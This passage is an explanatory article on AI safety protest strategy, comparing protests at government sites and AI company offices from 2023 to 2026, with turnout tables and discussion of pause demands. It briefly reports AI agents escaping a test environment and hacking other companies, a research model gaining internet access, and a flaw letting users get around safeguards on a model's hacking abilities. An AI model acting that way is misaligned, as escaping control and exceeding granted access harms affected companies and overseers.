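# Whether AI safety protests should target governments or AI company headquarters

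## Where AI safety groups protest and what they demand

AI safety protesters fear that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. They object to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The first protests took place in May 2023. Since then, campaigners have gathered outside parliaments, ministries and summits where governments discuss AI, and outside the offices of frontier AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few protests have drawn more than a few hundred people, so organisers have to think about where to protest.

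The usual demand is a pause in developing more capable frontier AI until developers can show that it is safe. Most groups want the pause to be international because of race dynamics, the pressure on each company or country to keep going because its rivals will. A company that stops alone risks falling behind less cautious competitors, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. Countries face the same problem, and the standard worry in the United States is that a pause would give China the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that America's leading developers were coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down and that none of them could risk doing it alone. Campaigners therefore tend to ask for everyone to stop at once, either through a treaty or through promises that take effect only if the other developers join in.

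### The groups

The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. It is now a network of national and local groups. PauseAI US, led by the former animal welfare activist Holly Elmore, shares the name but is a separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes, writing on behalf of PauseAI, stress that it has its own leadership and approach. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads PauseAI UK.

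Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to PauseAI's account in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, they did so because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI is best known for civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and non-violent lawbreaking such as blocking an entrance.

Stop the AI Race marches on company offices in San Francisco to demand that every major AI lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". This is the group's only demand, as quoted by the novelist Robin Sloan, who joined one of its marches. A company that made this commitment would not have to pause until its rivals made the same commitment and kept it.

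Pull the Plug, a British group, focuses instead on problems with AI already in use: misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the spread of data centres. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group calls on the government to regulate AI and says it aims to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control" of the technology. It has marched beside PauseAI UK but has not made a pause its central demand.

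### Site, addressee and demand

A protest's site (where people gather) is distinct from its addressee (whom they ask to act) and its demand (what they ask for). People protesting outside a company's office may not be asking the company for anything.

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and other groups marched through the King's Cross area of London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 in its press release. The marchers' main demand was that the heads of the leading AI companies say publicly that they would support a pause. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said that he would in principle, and the marchers asked the others to do the same, including the head of Anthropic, whose office was not on the route. The organisers described this as a first step towards binding international regulation, which chief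 executives cannot enact. They also criticised the British government, saying it had promised to make AI safety a priority but had since produced no legislation, "not even a consultation".

On 20 October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, one with a sign reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". They were part of a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August to push for federal legislation. It wanted a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could write the rules. Because the rally sought federal legislation, OpenAI's response would be the wrong way to judge it, even though it took place at the company's office.

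Activists from Stop the AI Race spent the spring and summer asking chief executives for a promise, then helped to ask Congress for a law. One of the group's organisers spoke at the October rally, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the group as a partner.

PauseAI's guide for local organisers says a protest can be held at a company headquarters, a parliament or a ministry, "whatever matches your message". It advises organisers to pick somewhere easy to reach, if possible on a day when something relevant is happening there. They should also have a clear ask and photograph the crowd close up, with a government building or a company logo behind it. The guide's one example of a more specific ask is that a particular government or politician support a pause. Putting the message before the site is sensible, but the guide leaves organisers to work out whom the message is for.

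### Protests from 2023 to 2026

PauseAI has protested at both company and government sites since its first weeks. It counts as its first public action a protest on 23 May 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where it demanded a summit on pausing AI. Although the protest was at a company's office, only governments could deliver the international summit PauseAI had in mind, and it has since written that its main goal at the time was to persuade one government to hold one. PauseAI's list of its 2023 protests includes even earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The list also shows protests at the United Nations building in New York and Parliament Square in London by 8 June. These early protests were tiny. Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he and one other man were the only participants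 in the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind.

For the next two years, protests aimed at governments followed the schedule of the AI summits. PauseAI demonstrated at Bletchley Park in November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit. It held protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the London protest took place outside the technology ministry. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, PauseAI called protests in several cities to demand that the meeting focus mainly on safety (PauseAI, *Next International Protest*).

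Turnout figures are the weakest part of the record, because many come from organisers and some have changed. PauseAI put turnout at the London march of February 2026 at "more than 300" on the day and "around 500" in a later listing. For the San Francisco march of 21 March, the event page (Stop The AI Race, 2026) shows 189 registrations under the heading "went", which doesn't prove that 189 people attended. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, the first stop. According to Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history so far. He may well be right, because earlier US protests were small.

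Independent evidence of turnout is stronger for July, when Hunter (2026) photographed a march of hundreds for *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. In *A future worth fighting for*, PauseAI US's organising director, Felix De Simone, puts attendance at the April rally at the US Capitol at close to 100. The highest figure is around 1,000, for a rally on 21 November 2026 that PauseAI described as its largest to date. It comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article on a small news site that gives neither the rally's location nor the source of the count.

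Other actions were much smaller. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported that about two dozen people rallied outside the software industry conference in September. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reported that Elliot Callender, 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 2 December.

In the table, a dash stands where the source gives no detail.

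| Date | Site | Addressee | Demand | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft's lobbying office, Brussels | Governments | A summit on pausing AI | — | PauseAI |
| 1 Nov 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Governments | An international pause | — | PauseAI |
| 12 Feb 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | — | — | — | PauseAI |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries; in London, the technology ministry | Governments, before the Seoul summit | Regulate AI companies and freeze new frontier models | — | Gordon |
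| Feb 2025 | Paris and other cities | Paris summit hosts and delegates | Make safety the focus | — | PauseAI |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Google DeepMind | Keep its safety commitments | "Biggest protest yet", no number | PauseAI |
| 28 Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Meta, London | Chief executives; also the UK government | Publicly back a pause | More than 300; later "around 500" | PauseAI |
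| 21 Mar 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Chief executives | Conditional commitment | "Dozens" at the first stop; 189 sign-ups | Campbell |
| 13 Apr 2026 | US Capitol, Washington | Congress | A treaty to pause AI | Close to 100 | De Simone |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Chief executives | Conditional commitment | Hundreds | Hunter; Sloan |
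| 15 Sept 2026 | Downing Street, London | UK government | Stop firms developing the next generation of AI | — | Foot |
| 17 Sept 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | — | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 Oct 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Congress | A freeze, then rules | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 Nov 2026 | — | — | A moratorium on advanced AI | Around 1,000 | Mills |
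| From 23 Nov 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Anthropic | "Stop", on the striker's sign | One hunger striker | Pho |
| 5 Dec 2026 | March from the BBC to Downing Street, London | UK government | State controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds | Mills |

### Whether the sites have shifted

AI safety groups have protested both at company offices and at summits or government buildings throughout, with no steady shift from one to the other. Of the six main protests before 2026, three took place at company offices and three at summits or ministries. Of the ten in 2026, five took place at company offices, three at seats of government and one at a conference; one has no reported location. These counts cover only the main protests, and dozens of smaller ones could change the proportions either way. Of the sixteen protests, eight took place at company offices, but only five clearly directed their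 main demand at a company, while eight directed theirs at governments.

Until early 2025, campaigners targeting governments followed the international AI summits, but they later turned to their own governments. In February 2026, while world leaders were meeting in India for the next summit, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. It also advertised a demonstration for the following week outside the European Parliament, to call on the EU to open treaty talks. Protests at the Capitol and Downing Street came later.

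There are also signs of a turn towards government in the autumn of 2026. London's campaigners had marched past company offices in February, but in September and December they went to Downing Street. The October rally in San Francisco was still held at a company site, but it addressed its demands to government. Each of these three events had different organisers, and two involved groups that were new to the cause and had their own aims. Irreplaceable existed to win federal legislation, and Extinction Rebellion, the climate group that ran the December march with Pull the Plug, was concerned about data centres' energy use. Meanwhile, Callender was on hunger strike outside Anthropic. It is too early to call this a change of strategy across the movement.

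Geography probably explains much of the pattern. San Francisco has AI company headquarters, Washington has Congress, and London has both company headquarters and the national government within a few miles of each other. Some protesters have chosen company sites that are also connected to government, such as Microsoft's Brussels office. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on 10 August 2026 students spent two hours occupying another such site, the Washington office from which OpenAI lobbies legislators.

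## Putting the pressure on governments

The case for targeting governments starts with competition between developers. If one company stops developing frontier AI, it falls behind while its rivals continue. A government can order every developer on its territory to stop at the same time, so that none falls behind a domestic rival. Stopping developers abroad requires a treaty, which only states can sign, so campaigners who accept this argument protest to make politicians willing to negotiate one.

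PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes two routes to an international pause, one of which is a treaty that a few countries initiate, probably at a summit, and others join later. PauseAI cites as precedents the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These bans show that such treaties are possible, but neither required governments to give up a technology from which they expected as much wealth and military power as they expect from AI.

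The other route is to target the makers of AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips that developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI proposes lobbying these companies and the governments with leverage over them, reasoning that the whole AI industry would stop if any of the three did. This overstates the effect, because developers could keep training with the chips they already own. Still, this route makes the governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands more important targets, since the three companies are based there. It also weakens the usual objection to pressing a single company, because a supplier with no close competitor has less reason to fear that a rival will take its place.

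### Why a persuaded politician may do nothing

PauseAI has given two different explanations for why politicians haven't acted. Its theory of change blames a lack of information and emotional understanding, which good briefings might fix. Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, later argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that politicians lack a political incentive to act.

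Advocates of pressuring governments imagine a policy expert briefing a member of the European Parliament. She believes the expert but does nothing, because she would have to take on an industry whose money her government wants and move before her more cautious colleagues, and none of her voters write to her about AI. If many of them had been writing for six months and seemed likely to remember the issue at the next election, it would be politically feasible for her to act on the same briefing.

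Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares a politician to a fund manager, who keeps his clients when he loses money along with the rest of the market but not when he loses it alone. A visible constituency makes it safer for a politician to speak up because she is no longer alone.

The story is based on a real conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. That is only one conversation, and her request could have been a polite way of declining. A PauseAI Australia volunteer gives a second anecdote in a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post. At the volunteer's first meeting with a politician's office, a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although polls showed widespread concern.

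Protests show how many people care and how much. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress political leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Experts supply the argument, while protesters and letter-writers, whose letters needn't be eloquent, provide evidence that voters support it.

This is a reason to address governments, but it doesn't settle where to protest. Da Rui and Fournes count the London march of February 2026, which went past company offices, among PauseAI's main achievements. An MP can read about a crowd outside OpenAI as easily as about one outside Parliament. If Da Rui and Fournes are right, whether some of the protesters can vote for her matters more than where they gather.

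They don't think that a constituency is enough. They list five conditions for a pause:

- a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework ready to use
- the capacity to turn a sudden crisis into political action

PauseAI says it can work on the first, third and last of these and leaves the others mainly to experts and policy organisations. Da Rui and Fournes concede that earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without a strong constituency, but they argue that an AI moratorium needs one because companies and governments have much stronger incentives to keep developing the technology.

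### Lobbying alongside protest

Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, has written that protests are a small part of the group's work and that most of its results came from "invisible volunteer lobbying". He has spent far more of his own time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than on protests. He thinks the two activities support each other, since protests attract volunteers who go on to lobby and make the group recognisable enough to get meetings.

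PauseAI US has drawn similar conclusions from lobbying Congress. After talking to 16 congressional offices, its Washington lobbyist reported that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that they were more receptive than one might expect. He feared that if PauseAI US stayed away, Congress would hear only from groups that describe AI as an arms race with China. He spent a lot of time stressing that humans could lose control of AI whichever country built it. He also argued that an international pause was feasible, citing nuclear agreements and ways to verify a treaty, such as tracking chips and detecting large training runs.

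In April 2026 the organisation arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty volunteers, around the same time as its rally at the Capitol. The volunteers first asked for support for a treaty and for public statements about extinction risk. As a compromise, they could ask for support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. One volunteer found the meetings promising but hard to judge, since staffers are polite to everyone. They thought the rally was good for the group's morale but saw little attention from outsiders. Anyone planning a protest at a legislature should probably book meetings with staff first.

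### Miller's million-person march

Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, describes one of two ways his group might bring about a pause as becoming a special interest group, modelled on the American sugar lobby. It would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each MP, who contact politicians whenever they deal with AI. At the time he had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would reliably turn up to events. Counting anyone who gives five hours a month, he put the chance of reaching 10,000 before transformative AI arrives at about 20%, or 50% if he had ten staff.

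The other scenario is a mass movement. Protests double in size every seven months until a serious but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK then calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

A commenter tried to quantify this. He is probably Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, since Miller calls him Michael and he thanks Miller for hosting a screening of Trazzi's film. He calculated that if a protest of 300 people in early 2026 doubled every seven months, it would reach about 10,000 by February 2029, when he thought AI might surpass top human experts. The catastrophe would then have to multiply turnout by another hundred, to about a million.

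He then multiplied three probabilities: 0.5 that the growth trend holds, 0.1 that a large enough warning event occurs, and 0.1 that the government responds to the protest. This gives 0.005, or 0.5%. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is fairly likely to act after such an event. He put the chance of the event at 0.3 but stressed that he was very uncertain.

Multiplying the probabilities is still correct when events depend on one another, as long as each one is conditional on the earlier events. The last figure must therefore be the chance that the government acts, given that a catastrophe has happened and a million people are in Westminster. Miller gave no number for this, so the 0.5 and 0.8 below are illustrations.

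| Growth trend holds | Warning event | Government responds | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% | The commenter's |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5% | Miller's figure for the event |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% | A more responsive government |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 7.5% | Both changes |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12% | A very responsive government |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% | Both changes, but growth probably falters |

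Using Miller's figure for the event triples the answer, while assuming a more responsive government multiplies it by five or eight. So most of the disagreement is about how a government would behave in a situation that has never arisen.

The growth figure is also uncertain. The commenter pointed out that about half of the 300 marchers in February had come with Pull the Plug. Starting from 150 would halve the projected crowd in 2029 and double the surge needed, to about two hundredfold. Miller thought 150 was too low, but agreed that nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise. If PauseAI's rally in November 2026 drew around 1,000 people, as reported, growth has since been faster than the trend, which would have given about 730.

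A small test of the warning event came in July 2026, a few weeks after Miller's post, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The main protests recorded over the next few months drew between two dozen and about 1,000 people. Miller had something much worse in mind, but the incident suggests that an alarming event can dominate discussion among AI experts without leading to mass protests.

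Even the million-person march would only secure a British promise to start talks. If those talks had a one-in-ten chance of producing a treaty that bound the main developers, the 7.5% in the table would fall to 0.75%. That could still be a reasonable bet for an organisation that costs about £100,000 a year, depending on what else the money could do.

### Whether governments can stop a model

All of this assumes that a government could stop a frontier developer if it wanted to. The United States showed in June 2026 that it can at least stop a company from selling its models. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable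 5* (2026), and it did so that evening. On 30 June, it announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026).

Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that blocked users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the policy expert Dean Ball speculated that some people worried about extinction might welcome the directive because it could slow AI development.

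The episode is mixed evidence for campaigners who target governments. A government department took two leading models off the market within hours and without a new law. But the order lasted less than three weeks and covered access to finished models, whereas a pause would have to cover the training of new ones. The government also acted on national security grounds, with no sign that voters had demanded it, which counts against the view that politicians need a constituency before they will act. A constituency might matter more for making restrictions last and apply to every company.

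### Slow legislatures

Congress has been much slower than the Commerce Department. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill, but senators said none of these proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

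The proposals have since become stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to what protesters want, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Congress has passed none of these bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

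Sceptics can also point to California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, submit to yearly audits and be able to shut their models down in an emergency. Frontier AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters of a mass movement conclude instead that if the industry can defeat even a moderate bill, expert advice and compromise won't be enough, and politicians will need pressure from voters.

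Under that reply, no outcome could count against the theory, because a bill's success would show that public pressure works and its failure would show that there wasn't enough. A better test would compare politicians who have heard from many constituents with similar ones who have not. PauseAI may soon be able to attempt this. It has a tool for emailing representatives, and da Rui and Fournes say it is setting up a system to log contacts and responses.

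New York, Illinois and California have all enacted frontier AI safety laws since SB 1047. But on 3 September 2026, five of these laws' sponsors called on AI companies to negotiate limits on the pace of development among themselves, with independent verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said this should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Coming from people who have passed such laws, this is a good argument against leaving the companies alone while a treaty is years away.

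A law might also pass and do harm. One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post relayed a worry that AI companies would co-opt a popular movement and end up more entrenched by regulation. Da Rui answered that a precise demand and a well-organised movement make this less likely. Another commenter said that any attempt to regulate runs the same risk, so critics would have to show that captured regulation is worse than none.

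### China and other countries

The economist Christian Catalini raised the familiar worry about China in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

Da Rui and Fournes reply that PauseAI asks for a binding treaty and never for a unilateral pause, and that China is more cautious than the objection assumes. In 2024 a Communist Party plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety, and in 2025 China's AI safety framework added loss of control to the risks it tracks. Leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings about catastrophic risk. As evidence of less caution, da Rui and Fournes mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centres. A government can also be concerned about a risk and still refuse to accept inspections or give up its own programme.

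They also admit that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. Its protests mainly pressure European governments, which could convene talks, as Britain did at Bletchley Park, but oversee few of the leading developers. Ball, who by July worked at OpenAI, argued that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. If he is right, a protest in London or Brussels can help start negotiations, but Washington is the more important target among the places where these groups are active.

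### "They could just stop"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

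The open letter's signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers and reproduced in AI blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Zvi described the letter as the most important of its kind in years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates halting the race to superintelligence, thought the letter badly understated the danger.

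Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had a simpler complaint: "It is their company. They could just stop." If he is right, protesters who go to Parliament or Congress are too easy on the people responsible. The companies again cite race dynamics. Experts in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules so that a slowdown can be verified and enforced on everyone at the same time. Critics suspect that incumbents also want the rules to keep out new competitors.

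Sinofsky is right about short pauses. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July breach had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI was evidently able to do this despite commercial pressure, and without a law. A company is much less likely to stay paused for years while its rivals continue, so campaigners need governments for that kind of pause. In the meantime, a chief executive who signs a letter asking Washington for help could also make the conditional commitment that Stop the AI Race asks for, which requires no legislation.

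## Putting the pressure on AI companies

Campaigners protest at AI company offices for three main reasons. Outsiders can easily see who is opposing whom. Chief executives can grant some demands without waiting for a legislature. Blocking a door may also slow the company's work, or at least attract attention. A group can accept one of these reasons and reject the others, as PauseAI US does.

### A conflict that is easy to see

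When Michaël Trazzi interviewed Holly Elmore in early 2024 for The Inside View podcast episode *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she had organised one protest aimed at a company and one aimed at governments. At the company protest, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose its release of language models that anyone could download and modify. The other, held in a San Francisco park, was one of seven protests around the world before the British AI summit of 2023. Journalists were so much more interested in the Meta protest that Elmore almost couldn't keep up. She thought that people outside a company's building, asking it to stop, made a clearer story than people in a park discussing a meeting in another country.

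She also thought the Meta protest drew more attention because it might have been the first AI safety protest in the United States and because many journalists already had complaints about Meta. They asked her about those complaints as well, so some of the extra attention had little to do with AI risk. Her comparison is also a poor test of government sites, because the summit protesters were thousands of miles from the ministers they wanted to influence. A protest outside Congress on the day of a vote might be as easy to understand as the one at Meta.

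Partly because of this experience, Elmore chose OpenAI for her next protest, on 12 February 2024. She planned it for 4.30 pm so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. OpenAI's decision to drop a ban on military customers and work with the Pentagon prompted the protest, but she said the real reason for going there was that OpenAI was the leading developer.

Trazzi asked Elmore whether she had a smaller request than a complete pause. She said that she usually prepared one but found it "very performative", because she knew the company would refuse. She said small requests made the protesters look reasonable, but she had never recruited anyone through a newspaper article about one. She liked a listener's suggestion that OpenAI should reverse its military policy.

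Elmore had more hope of influencing employees. OpenAI's staff were well paid, did interesting work and were widely admired, and she knew some who would never have joined if the job had carried a social stigma. She thought even a few protesters standing outside for long enough might deter some recruits. Trazzi pointed out that the staff had recently rallied behind Sam Altman when the board tried to remove him, and that shaming them might only make them angry. Elmore accepted that stigma would probably affect only marginal cases.

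She didn't expect the company to deliver a pause, which she said "pretty much has to be government". Her strategy relies on legislation and a treaty for the pause, and treats a company's office as a good place to reach the public and discourage recruits.

### A promise that chief executives can make

Two years later, Trazzi was organising marches around a request that companies could grant. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) announced the march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for 21 March, and noted that Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause development from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Such a policy may require a company to pause alone, but the company can remove that requirement.

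The conditional commitment is an attempt to remove the cost of stopping alone. Suppose that there are only two companies, A and B, and rank the possible outcomes for A from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Outcome | A mainly fears falling behind | A wants to win the race |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 3 |
| A continues, B stops | 3 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| A stops, B continues | 1 | 1 |

In both columns, A refuses to stop alone but prefers a joint stop to a joint race, so it can make the conditional commitment without giving anything up. The columns differ in what A does once B has stopped. If A mainly fears falling behind, it will stop too, but if it wants to win, it does better by cheating, so its promise has to be enforced with inspections or penalties. Trazzi himself described the second kind of reasoning in the 2024 interview, saying that a chief executive may think it best to race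 ahead and then use the lead to spend time on safety.

The wording also lets two companies keep their promises while training new models forever, if each has promised to stop once the other has stopped. Companies would still have to agree on a date to stop and a way to check that everyone had done so. The demand that rivals stop "credibly" implies that checks are needed but doesn't specify any.

The promise also takes effect only if everyone takes part. Trazzi's announcement of the July march added China to the list of those who must stop, which makes the promise safer to give but less likely to take effect. If six developers each had an independent 80% chance of signing, all six would sign only about 26% of the time. In practice, each signature should make the next one easier to get, but if one major developer refused, the others would be released from their promise.

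Anthropic has come close to the wording that marchers want. Its in-house institute wrote in a post that if systems for verifying a pause existed and other frontier developers verifiably slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (reproduced in Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Trazzi objects that expecting to do something isn't committing to it. The objection is fair, although Anthropic's removal of its earlier pledge shows that a company can also withdraw a commitment.

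Elmore's experience with small requests doesn't seem to apply here. Sloan wrote that he joined because this march had a simple objective that companies could conceivably meet, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Other marchers cared less about the details. Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from AI safety circles and half from groups such as opponents of data centres.

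### From the companies to City Hall

By September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were calling for government intervention to pace frontier development. Trazzi wrote that the US government had not yet responded, and announced a 17 September march from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. The marchers would ask San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. They would also invite AI company employees to join them.

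About two dozen people rallied outside the Dreamforce software conference, according to Torrez's report, compared with hundreds in July. Trazzi had given only two days' notice, which probably explains part of the drop. The demand was also much weaker than it sounded. The city might make life difficult for people who work in the companies' offices there, but it couldn't stop the companies from training their largest models, because they do that in data centres outside San Francisco.

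The plan shows how quickly a company campaign can turn into a government campaign. Once chief executives say they want the government to act, protesters can press them for a firmer promise or go to the officials who haven't responded, and Stop the AI Race tried to do both in one morning.

### What companies have delivered

Besides its pause after the July breach, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

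Neither pause was the one marchers had asked for. Each company acted alone, chose its own terms and gave reasons other than protest. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and its rivals haven't stopped. A simultaneous pause should postpone those capabilities by much longer, which is the best argument for asking companies to make their promises conditional on one another.

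Coordination also creates a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The allegation may fail in court, but if general statements of support are enough to bring a lawsuit, company lawyers will worry more about a promise that depends on what rivals do.

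Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Campaigners who want companies to coordinate can therefore make the modest but useful request that the government tell companies what they may legally agree to.

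### Blocking the entrance

Stop AI wanted to obstruct OpenAI rather than win a promise from it. In October 2024 the group announced that its members would sit in front of the company's gate in San Francisco, accept arrest and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. It claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. One of its organisers, however, expected the blockade only to annoy OpenAI and draw attention. He thought stopping AI would require many communities to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies use.

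Stop AI cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, and argued that OpenAI and the government were ignoring this majority. UnHerd (2026) compared the group's approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasted it with the AI safety movement's tradition of working with labs and think tanks.

The trial was part of Stop AI's plan. Defendants would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Climate activists had used it with mixed results. Stop AI hoped an acquittal would let it legally keep blocking entrances.

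The case that reached a jury concerned a blockade on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS*, protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

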